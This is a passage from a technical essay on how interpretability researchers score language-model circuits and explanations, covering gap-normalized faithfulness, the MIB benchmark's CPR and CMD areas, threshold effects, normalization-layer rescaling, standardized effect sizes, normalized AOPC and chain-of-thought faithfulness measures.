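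Odds ratios avoid both problems, but they are harder to interpret, and groups can share an odds ratio that differs from the one computed from their average probabilities. If a patch has an odds ratio of 7.4 on each of two equally common types of prompt, with starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the average probability rises from 0.5 to 0.72, an odds ratio of only 2.5. Epidemiologists still disagree about which relative measure carries over best to new populations.

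The case for also reporting absolute effects is less controversial. Decisions depend on how many people a treatment helps, and that number can't be calculated from the relative risk without the starting risk. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes.

For interventions on networks, the scales answer different causal questions:

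| Scale | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Absolute change | If we sampled many outputs, how much more often would this answer appear? |
| Relative change | By what factor does the intervention multiply the answer's probability? |
| Share of the remaining room | What share of the probability of not giving this answer does the intervention remove? |
| Log odds ratio | How far does the intervention shift the balance between this answer and its alternatives? |

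The absolute change suits claims about a model's behavior, while the log odds ratio, like the logit difference, suits claims about how much a component contributes inside the network. Relative changes in small probabilities can help detect weak signals, but they are poor evidence that a component has much influence on what the model writes.

### Whether researchers still use relative scores

Researchers still use relative scores for mathematical tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes activations from a run in which the model writes out its reasoning and patches them into a run in which the model answers directly. Its "patch effect" is the fall in the probability of the original answer, divided by that answer's probability after the patch. This is the r′ term in the formula by Stolfo and colleagues.

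If a patch lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.5 to 0.05, its effect is 9, and if it lowers it to 0.005, the effect is 99, although the second patch removes only 10% more probability. The paper acknowledges that the score can grow without bound and plots it on a log scale. The log scale makes extreme values easier to read, but a patch that simply damages the model can still score highly because the formula does not include the probability of the correct answer.

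*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) intervenes on the text of math problems rather than on activations. It averages the relative changes in the probabilities of the old and new correct answers, an idea it credits to Finlayson and colleagues. It also records whether the model's predicted answer changes. The publication may reprint older work, so it is weaker evidence of current practice.

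Two recent studies of bias use absolute measures instead. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) cites Vig and colleagues but reports the probabilities of the expected and opposite gender, the gap between them, and how often the model prefers each. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) tests how a model's answers change when it is given a persona such as "Asian student" or "bad student". Its "relative logit difference" is the change in the correct answer's logit minus the average change across all four options, so it involves no division. These studies are too few to establish a trend.

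The notation can also mislead. When Opiełka and colleagues steered a model toward giving the opposite of "salty", they reported that the probability of "sweet" changed by "+56%". They meant that it rose 56 percentage points, from 2% to about 58%. The relative change would be about +2,800%. Reporting the probabilities before and after the intervention would remove the ambiguity and let readers calculate any of these scores.

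## Scores above 100%, thresholds and areas under curves

A gap-normalized score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, even though it looks like a share of a whole. When Rai and colleagues tested circuits on several versions of each task, 125 of their 817 scores were outside this range, with extremes of −85% and 249%. They published the scores unchanged because cutting them off at 0% and 100% would have misrepresented a sizable part of the data. With a cutoff, for example, a circuit that scores 150% would look like a perfect match for the full model.

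### Why scores leave the range

One cause of scores above 100% is that some components push against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −1.0, the helpful components together add 6.0, and the suppressing components subtract 2.0. If these contributions are additive, the full model reaches 3.0, as in the running example.

| What the circuit contains | Logit difference | Gap-normalized score |
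|---|---|---|
| All helpful and all suppressing components | 3.0 | 100% |
| All helpful components, no suppressing ones | 5.0 | 150% |
| Helpful components worth 4.0, no suppressing ones | 3.0 | 100% |
| Suppressing components only | −3.0 | −50% |

The circuit in the third row lacks a third of the helpful contribution and all of the suppression, yet it scores 100% because the two omissions cancel. Hanna and colleagues suspected a similar cancellation in their circuit for naming categories.

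Errors can also cancel between prompts, as Miller and colleagues suspected in the IOI circuit. If all gaps are equal, a circuit that recovers 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half averages 100%. An average of 100% means only that the circuit and the model have the same average output, which can happen even if they compute it differently.

A poor lower reference can also push scores out of range by shrinking the gap between it and the upper reference. If the lower reference were 2.5 instead of −1.0, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.5 would score 200% instead of 112.5%, and one with 2.0 would score −100% instead of 75%.

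The scores above 100% in the tables from Rai and colleagues probably have more than one cause. They used prompts that list eight objects in boxes to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The circuit scored 106% on new eight-object prompts, 114% on prompts with four objects, 155% with three and 198% with two. The model answers only 68% of the two-object prompts correctly, compared with 98% of those with five objects. Its preference for the right answer is therefore probably weaker on the short prompts, which would make the gap smaller and inflate the score. The circuit may also really do better than the model on these prompts. The raw logit differences would show how much each cause contributes.

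The −85%, by contrast, comes from a circuit that plain EAP found in GPT-2 small for IOI sentences with three people. Rai and colleagues tested it on the same kind of sentence, where the circuit from EAP-IG scored 56% and the circuit from patching every edge individually scored 106%. The three circuits share the same references, so a small gap between those references cannot explain differences this large, and the main cause must be the choice of edges.

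### The area under the curve and the distance from 1

A single score also depends on how large the researchers allow the circuit to be. To compare search methods without choosing one size, Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes in their benchmark, MIB:

1. The method gives every edge or component an importance score.
2. The researchers build circuits that contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing edges.
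3. They calculate the gap-normalized score f of each circuit.
4. They plot f against the share of edges k, connect the points with straight lines, and measure two areas.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

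CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures, CPR and CMD, because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR suits researchers looking for components that help the model do a task, while CMD suits those trying to explain everything the model does on the task, including what works against the right answer.

Because the horizontal axis is the share of edges, the largest circuits dominate both areas. The table gives the weight that the straight-line method assigns to each size, along with scores for two invented search methods:

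| Share of edges | Weight | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.75% | 30% | 80% |
| 2% | 2% | 60% | 120% |
| 5% | 4% | 80% | 150% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 90% | 160% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 150% |
| 50% | 40% | 100% | 130% |
| 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Method A has a CPR of 0.96 and a CMD of 0.03, while method B has a CPR of 1.28 and a CMD of 0.30. Method B scores better on CPR because the area above 1 raises its score, and worse on CMD because an overshoot of 50 points counts as much as a shortfall of 50 points. Yet method B comes closer to the model at every size from 0.2% to 2%, where researchers hope to find circuits small enough to understand. The five smallest sizes have a combined weight of 3.4%, so they hardly affect either result.

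A method whose circuits matched the model at every circuit size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If a method's circuits never overshoot, its CPR and CMD add to 1, so any CPR above 1 requires overshooting. The highest CPR in the benchmark's main results is 3.20, for EAP-IG on IOI in the language model Gemma-2 2B. The full model contributes 0.25 to this area, so the smaller circuits score about 390% on average, weighted as in the table. They favor the right name far more strongly than Gemma does, so they are useful for locating helpful components but are poor copies of the model.

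### What the benchmark's IOI scores mean

Mueller and colleagues report the following scores for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Search method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Patching each edge individually | 2.30 | 0.02 |

The scores for random edges are what we would expect if random circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole model. In that case, the final point would add 0.25 to CPR, and the other nine sizes would add 0.75 to CMD.

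A CMD of 0.03 is much better than 0.75, but it does not imply that very small circuits work. A method would also score 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% and matched the model exactly at 5% (about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small) and above.

EAP with mean ablation can score 0.29 on both measures because each measure is computed on different circuits. The same circuits could not produce both scores, since a CPR of 0.29 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 0.71. Mueller and colleagues select the edges with the highest scores for CPR, which favors edges that help the right answer, but for CMD they select the edges with the largest absolute scores, which also includes edges that suppress it. A reader therefore cannot assume that a circuit with a CPR of 2.30 also has a CMD of 0.02.

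Uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's search method, trains its selection of edges to reproduce the model's output distribution. Its CPR and CMD scores add up to 1, as they should for circuits that do not overshoot. It scores well below EAP-IG on CPR but matches it on CMD, so the 0.88 gap in CPR is not evidence that EAP-IG explains the model better.

### Why noise raises CMD

Sampling errors affect the two areas differently. Suppose a method's circuits truly match the model at every size, but each measured score has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Positive and negative errors are about equally likely, so CPR would still average close to 1 over many test sets. But the absolute value in CMD counts errors of +10 and −10 points as the same distance, so they don't cancel. For normally distributed errors, the average distance is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors. CMD would therefore average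 about 0.06 instead of 0, even though the full model's score is always exactly 1.

A method whose circuits truly recover half of the gap would be almost unaffected, because errors of this size rarely push its scores past 100%. Noise therefore makes the best methods look worse but has little effect on poor ones. Testing at ten sizes barely reduces the problem, because all ten scores use the same prompts and the same gap.

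Each IOI test set in the benchmark has 1,000 prompts, but the multiple-choice task, which asks about the colors of objects, has only 50, so its standard errors would be about 4.5 times as large if the variation between prompts were the same. Even on IOI, patching each edge individually had a CMD of 0.02 on the public test set and 0.01 on the private one, so a difference of 0.01 between two methods means little.

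CMD also misses errors that cancel across prompts. It takes the absolute value only after the score has been averaged over prompts, so a circuit that recovers 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half adds nothing to CMD.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

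One team combined existing methods, and its most successful entry, Hybrid-Ens, averages the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from a method that learns which edges to remove. Another team improved how circuits are built from edge scores. It recalculated the scores on resampled prompts and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. It then filled a fixed proportion of each circuit with the most helpful edges and the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute scores. Changing that proportion makes the circuit more suited to either CPR or CMD. The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

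The table compares some of the results with EAP-IG, one of the strongest existing methods:

| Entry | Model and task | CPR (EAP-IG) | CMD (EAP-IG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Ens | GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.43 (1.85) | 0.03 (0.03) |
| Edge selection | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | 1.22 (1.05) | 0.45 (0.14) |
| Path scoring | GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.24 (1.85) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Path scoring | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.35 (1.63) | 0.57 (0.02) |

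Hybrid-Ens gained on CPR but not on CMD. The edge-selection method improved CPR on the multiple-choice task, but its CMD more than tripled. This is surprising because the method did especially well on CMD elsewhere, scoring 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI in four models. Circuits that overshoot or circuits that fall short could explain the poor result, and the published areas cannot be used to tell which happened. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method appears to depend on the metric.

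Small gains also depend on the test set. The submissions ran on the private prompts, but the EAP-IG scores they are compared with match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public prompts. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the edge-selection method's CPR of 1.71 is higher than EAP-IG's public score of 1.63 but lower than its private score of 1.73. Hybrid-Ens's gain on GPT-2 small is too large for the choice of test set to matter, since EAP-IG scores 1.89 on the private prompts.

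### How a threshold becomes a circuit size

Researchers often study the smallest circuit that reaches a target score, such as the 85% that Hanna and colleagues used. This reduces a continuous curve to a statement like "the circuit contains 10% of the model".

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied an 80% threshold to two models that take both speech and text, to study why they tend to believe the text when the two conflict. The resulting circuits contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. The later experiments use these sizes, so removing the text circuit, for example, removed twice as large a share of Qwen2-Audio's components as of Ultravox's. If the researchers tested no size between 10% and 20%, Qwen2-Audio might have needed only slightly more than 10% to reach the threshold.

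Cho and colleagues also compare circuits of equal size and find that audio circuits generally score lower than text circuits. They infer that the models spread audio processing over more components. This comparison does not depend on the 80% threshold, but the two kinds of circuit still have separate gaps.

A threshold with no upper limit also favors circuits that leave out suppressing components. In the example with helpful components worth 6.0 and suppressing ones worth −2.0, a score of 85% requires a net contribution of 3.4. A circuit with no suppressing components needs helpful components worth 3.4, while one with all the suppressing components needs 5.4, so the less complete circuit passes with fewer edges. Requiring a score within a range, for example 85% to 115%, would rule out large overshoots but not omissions whose effects cancel out.

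### A comparison that depends on the threshold

The choice of threshold can decide which of two models appears simpler. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens. The standard copy had ordinary training. The robust copy also had to predict text while an attack shifted its token embeddings to raise the loss. Both still solved more than 99% of IOI prompts. Elimadi then used EAP-IG to find circuits of increasing size and recorded the first one to reach each threshold:

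| Threshold | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness the standard model has the smaller subgraph, at 80% and 85% the two models tie, and at 95% the robust model's subgraph is an eighth of the size of the standard model's. Elimadi counts only subgraphs that reach 85% as circuits, and concludes that robust training produces smaller circuits when the required faithfulness is high. Three other robust models, trained with different settings, also had smaller circuits than the same standard model at 90% and 95%. In a new pair trained on a different collection of text, the robust model again had the smaller circuit at 90% and 95%, but it also had the smaller subgraph at 70%.

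The exact ratios are less certain, because the standard model's curve is nearly flat in this region. It scores 89% with 2,000 edges, 90% with 4,000 and 91% with 8,000, so lowering the threshold from 90% to 89% would halve the size of its circuit. The scores come from 200 prompts, and Rai and colleagues' IOI scores had margins of roughly ±2 to 7 points on test sets of that size.

The curves also do not always rise as edges are added. The robust model reaches 97% with 2,000 edges, drops to 92% with 4,000, then climbs to 98% with 8,000. If we require every larger circuit to stay above 95% too, the robust model needs 8,000 edges instead of 2,000. The standard model still needs 16,000, so its circuit is twice as large as the robust model's rather than eight times as large.

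At the lower end of the IOI curves, with one, two or four edges, the standard model scores −97% and the robust model −98%. A network with only four clean edges should behave almost like the corrupted run and score close to 0%, as it does on Greater-Than. Elimadi suggests that the IOI circuits include harmful edges, because the method ranks edges by absolute size. But the scores would also be near −100% if 0% stood for a logit difference of zero instead of the corrupted run's value. The corrupted prompts swap the two names, so the corrupted run's logit difference should be roughly the negative of the full model's.

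If that is the explanation, the scores are plain ratios, and we can convert them with the formula from the discussion of lower references. At 85%, the standard model would then have the smaller circuit, with 512 edges against the robust model's 1,000. At 90%, the two circuits would be the same size. At 95%, the robust model would still have the smaller circuit, with 1,000 edges against 4,000 or 8,000. Robust training would still help at high faithfulness, but it would start to help at a different threshold.

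An area under the curve doesn't require a threshold, but it depends on the choice of horizontal axis. Elimadi plots the scores against the logarithm of the number of edges, which gives the standard model the larger area, 0.87 against 0.60. If we plot the same scores against the share of edges, as in MIB, the areas are about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one. The logarithmic axis gives the step from 1 edge to 2 as much width as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so the standard model's lead among small circuits adds more to its area. On the linear axis, circuits with more than 1,000 edges, where the robust model scores higher, take up 97% of the width.

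## Comparing scores across tasks and models

Rai and colleagues note that researchers generally accept a circuit once it reaches 80% faithfulness on new prompts. Researchers apply this target to very different models and tasks. But normalization fully removes only differences in logit scale, so 80% may not mean the same thing in two models that differ in other ways.

### What dividing by the gap cancels

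Suppose a second model produces exactly the same logits as the one in the running example, but multiplied by 2. The logit differences of the full model, the circuit and the corrupted run become 6.0, 4.0 and −2.0. The circuit's shortfall doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, but so does the gap, and the score stays at 75%. With two possible answers, the other measures do not stay the same:

| Logits multiplied by | Circuit's shortfall in logits | Logit difference recovered | Probability recovered | KL recovered |
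|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 75% | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 75% | 98% | 99.5% |

Doubling the logits raises the probability to 0.998 for the full model and 0.982 for the circuit. The probability curve is nearly flat in this range, so the difference between them shrinks to 0.016. Dividing by the gap cannot undo this because softmax is not linear. A more confident model's circuits can therefore score higher on probability or KL recovery without being any better.

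The gap can also differ for reasons unrelated to scale. Suppose a circuit adds 3.0 to the corrupted run's logit difference in two models, but other components add 1.0 in the first model and 3.0 in the second. The circuit scores 75% in the first and 50% in the second. The lower score correctly measures the circuit's share of the second model's behavior, but it doesn't mean the circuit has a weaker effect there.

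### When ablation changes the scale

The scale cancels only if it is the same in every run used in the formula. Ablation can change the scale because a normalization layer just before the final matrix divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, and removing a component usually changes that length.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the consequence for an attention head that no later component reads. If S is the divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after ablation, the correct token's logit changes by

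Δlogit = (S / S′ − 1) × logit + (S / S′) × ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If ablation shortens the residual stream, S / S′ is greater than 1 and the normalization layer amplifies everything that remains. The same holds for the difference between two logits. A ratio of 1.02 increases a logit difference of 10 by 0.2, which is substantial given that a direct effect above 1 is already large for a head.

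In the running example, a ratio of 1.1 in the circuit run would raise the circuit's logit difference from 2.0 to 2.2 and its score from 75% to 80%, even though the circuit would not contain any more information about the answer.

This amplification is a form of self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for an ablated part. The backup heads in the IOI circuit were an early example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text after ablating single heads in models of several families and sizes.

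The scale was measured directly for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio S / S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to that logit. Only the normalization layer could have caused this, since no later component reads the head's output.

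Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. The estimate is rough because dividing by each token's direct effect produced extreme values. They kept only the top 2% of tokens and clipped each fraction to between 0% and 100%. After clipping, an average of 30% could also mean that normalization compensates fully on 30% of tokens and not at all on the others.

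If ablation rescales one model more than another, equally important components will seem less important in the model that is rescaled more. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the divisor at its value from the intact run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the divisor at every normalization layer of GPT-2 small while searching for backup heads in the IOI circuit, which raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.941 to 0.983. Backup heads are therefore not an artifact of rescaling, which made them harder to find by also amplifying unrelated heads.

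Freezing the normalization layers is useful for comparing how much components contribute. Researchers who want to know what the ablated model would output should leave these layers unfrozen, because the amplification is part of that model's computation.

### Dividing by the spread of the data

Statisticians have long disagreed about a similar way of making effects comparable. The standardized mean difference, often called Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation of individual values within the groups:

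d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 0) / pooled standard deviation

The main objection to d is that it mixes the size of an effect with the variety of the sample. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference by 1.0 on average in each of two sets of prompts. The first set uses one template, and its logit differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The second set uses many templates, and the standard deviation is 2.0. The patch has a d of 2.0 on the first set and 0.5 on the second, although its average effect is the same.

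Standardized regression coefficients have this problem too. Each is the ordinary coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the outcome. *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) criticized using them as measures of effect. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* cites that paper among decades of criticism, and explains that the coefficients mix the relationship between two variables with how much each one varies in the sample.

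In an example from the University of Notre Dame's *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization*, two populations follow the same causal equations and differ only in the variance of the initial cause. All of their standardized coefficients differ, so the populations appear to have nothing in common. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* therefore advises against using standardized coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations.

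Baguley's *Standardized or simple effect size* (2009) names three things that distort standardized effects: unreliable measurements, a restricted range of values, and differences in study design. All three also occur in research on neural networks. If a language model grades the outputs inconsistently, its errors increase the standard deviation and lower d. If researchers drop prompts with unusually high or low logit differences, they reduce the standard deviation and raise d.

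Patching measures the same prompt twice, so researchers could calculate d by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the logit difference or by the standard deviation of the change itself. If the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 both before and after the patch, and the two values have a correlation of 0.95, the change has a standard deviation of 0.63. An average change of 1.0 then gives a d of 0.5 with the first method and 1.6 with the second.

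Zhang and Nanda's rule for detecting attention heads, which requires an effect at least two standard deviations from the mean, also depends on the spread of effects across heads. If a model has a few extremely influential heads, they raise the standard deviation, so a head that would pass in another model can fail.

Like a standard deviation, the gap depends on the prompts. A narrow set of prompts can make a score look more general than it is. When Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between versions of a task, the circuits transferred in both directions for all 9 pairs of sequence completion versions, but for only 3 of 21 pairs of IOI versions. A score of 80% on one version of IOI is therefore weaker evidence about the task as a whole than 80% on one version of sequence completion.

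### The case for standardizing

Supporters of standardization point out that raw effects often cannot be compared. *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis* (2025) accepts raw differences for outcomes with a common unit, such as blood pressure, but considers standardization essential when studies use different scales. An article in *The Psychologist* makes the same case for psychology, where many measures are used only in the study that introduced them.

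For networks, this argument applies when one task uses a logit difference and another uses a probability difference, as in Hanna and colleagues' comparison of six tasks. It is weaker when both tasks use logit differences, because a logit difference of 1.0 means the same ratio of probabilities in every experiment.

Baguley doubts that standardizing makes arbitrary scales easier to interpret. He discusses a correlation of 0.24 between height and earnings, which many students learn to call small to moderate because height explains only 5.8% of the variance. The same correlation means that earnings rise by 0.24 standard deviations for each standard deviation of height, which some psychologists would find surprisingly large. But the effect is hard to judge without knowing how much height and earnings vary. Likewise, an effect reported as "80% of the gap" is hard to judge without knowing how large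 the gap is.

*A Note On Standardized Coefficients as Structural Parameters* defends standardization by arguing that theory sometimes calls for comparing standardized coefficients, and that researchers should ask which scale suits their variables. This is a good argument for using gap-normalized scores to measure what proportion of a model's own preference a circuit explains, but it does not justify using them to decide which of two models has the more influential circuit.

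The article in *The Psychologist* cites a recommendation to report both standardized and raw effects when the units are familiar. For circuits, that would mean reporting the gap in logits next to the percentage.

### Logistic coefficients and the hidden scale

Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, has a scale problem closer to that of logits. The sociologists Paul Allison and Carina Mood warned that its coefficients are hard to compare across groups. Suppose the outcome is "yes" whenever a hidden score is above zero, and that

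hidden score = βx + σe

where x is the cause, β its effect, e random variation with a standard logistic distribution, and σ the size of that variation. Doubling both β and σ would leave every outcome unchanged, so the data reveal only their ratio, β / σ. If β is 1.0 in two groups but σ is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, logistic regression gives coefficients of 1.0 and 0.5. The cause appears half as effective in the second group, although only the unexplained variation differs.

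The University of Notre Dame's *Supplemental Notes on Standardized Coefficients* describes several ways to standardize variables in logistic models. A simpler alternative is to compare ratios of coefficients. If two causes have effects β₁ and β₂ in the same group, σ cancels and the ratio of their coefficients is β₁ / β₂. A gap-normalized logit difference is also a ratio of two effects on one scale, so the problem with logistic coefficients is a reason to prefer it to raw logit differences when comparing models.

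A common reply is that the coefficients are correct when read as effects on the odds of the observed outcome, because the cause does change those odds less in the second group. On this view, the coefficients are a problem only for someone interested in the hidden score.

The reply is somewhat convincing for networks too, because we can observe their logits directly. If we sample from the models' probabilities over two answers, a model with a logit difference of 3.0 gives the wrong answer 4.7% of the time, and a model with a logit difference of 6.0 does so 0.25% of the time. The normalized score removes this difference in error rates, which matters to anyone who samples from the models. If we always take the most likely token, the two models give the same answer, and removing the scale does no harm.

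### When the best possible score differs between models

Even with the same scale, a perfect explanation can score higher in one model than in another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found this problem in the evaluation of feature attribution, which gives each word of an input a score for its importance to the model's output. To test these scores, researchers remove the words one by one and record how far the output falls. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall:

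AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words)], for i = 1 to N

Researchers measure comprehensiveness by removing the most important words first, and sufficiency by removing the least important words first. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

Edin and colleagues show the problem with two linear models that take four inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

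f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all inputs are 1, both models output 1.0, and the coefficients explain both outputs perfectly. Removing the inputs of f₁ from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, which averages 0.75. For f₂, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. The explanation of f₂ scores higher only because f₂ relies mostly on one input.

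Interactions between inputs can have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues also compare a model that needs only one input from each of two pairs with a model that needs both inputs from each pair. Explanations of the first model can score between 0.325 and 0.6, and explanations of the second between 0.65 and 0.925, so the worst possible explanation of the second model scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first.

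Their solution, normalized AOPC, finds the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could produce, and rescales the result:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Perfect explanations of f₁ and f₂ then both have a comprehensiveness of 100%. Rescaling can also reverse a comparison between imperfect explanations. Suppose that, for each model, an explanation swaps the two most important inputs:

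| Model | Lowest possible | Highest possible | AOPC with the swap | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 90% |
| f₂ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 77% |

The flawed explanation of f₂ has a higher AOPC than a perfect explanation of f₁. But the normalized scores reflect that the swap is a minor mistake in f₁, where the top two coefficients are 0.4 and 0.3, and a serious one in f₂, where they are 0.7 and 0.2.

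The limits also vary between real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues then compared rankings before and after normalization on five datasets of longer texts. In the table, a Kendall correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means half of all pairs swapped order.

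| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Attribution methods, comprehensiveness | Attribution methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept their order. The paper lists only three models for AG-News, where the correlation is 0.25. With so few models, a single swap between two of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

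The ranking of the methods also changed occasionally, even though all methods share the same limits on a given text. The limits differ between texts, so normalizing before averaging gives some texts more weight than others, just as averaging per-prompt ratios gives some prompts more weight.

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models, and say these studies may need re-evaluation. Models' scores can still differ after normalization. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews.

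Finding the limits takes a lot of computation because 12 words can be removed in 479 million orders. For longer texts, beam search builds up an order word by word and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000.

Gap-normalized circuit scores do not correct for this kind of difference. They are scaled between the scores of the ablated and intact models, not to the best score that a circuit of a given size could reach. Suppose the best circuit with 1% of the edges scores 82% in one model and 99% in another. A circuit of that size that scores 80% is nearly optimal in the first model but well below the best in the second. Nobody can test every possible circuit in a large model, but researchers can compare a circuit with the best one that a strong search finds at the same size, as Li and Janson did for IOI and Greater-Than.

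### Chain-of-thought faithfulness and accuracy

In research on chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its steps before answering, normalization can turn a measure of faithfulness into something close to a measure of accuracy. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed testing faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning and counting how often its answer stays the same. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably did not need the reasoning, so they treated frequent agreement as a sign of unfaithfulness. Among models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model was the most faithful by this measure.

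In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the test with three other model families on eight benchmarks. They noticed that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the question. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 100% of questions in ARC-Easy, a science test, but its accuracy was 23%. When they listed the choices in a different order for each condition, agreement on the content of the answer fell to 25%.

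To correct for this habit, they divided the rate of agreement by a normalizer, N. It is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter twice, without reasoning, when the choices are shuffled in between:

normalized unfaithfulness = agreement with and without reasoning / N

Across models and benchmarks, the raw score was almost unrelated to accuracy (R² = 0.025). Normalizing the score by dividing it by N raised R² to 0.740, and more accurate models appeared less faithful. Using a different order of choices in each condition, instead of dividing by N, gave an R² of 0.862.

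A simplified model explains why the correlation is so strong. Suppose each question has four choices, and a model knows the answer to a share a of the questions, with or without reasoning. It guesses at random on the rest. Then

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/4

agreement = a + (1 − a)/4

Agreement equals accuracy because correct answers always agree with each other, and random guesses agree as often as they are correct. After a random shuffle, the model picks the same letter a quarter of the time, so N is 1/4, and dividing by it makes normalized unfaithfulness four times the accuracy. The same relation holds for a model that always picks "A". Its agreement and N are both 100%, so it scores 1, which is four times its accuracy of 25%.

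The relationship does not hold if the model needs the reasoning. A model that guesses without reasoning but is always right with it has a normalized score of 1 and an accuracy of 100%. Such cases were probably rare in these benchmarks. For example, the largest Llama 2 model answered 76.7% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly without reasoning and 76.6% with it. On ARC-Easy, its accuracies were 92.4% and 91.8%, so its answers with and without reasoning must have agreed on at least 84% of questions, whatever role the reasoning played.

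Bentham and colleagues caution against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness. The normalizer removed the letter bias it was designed to remove, but most of the remaining differences between models were differences in accuracy.

### What later studies found

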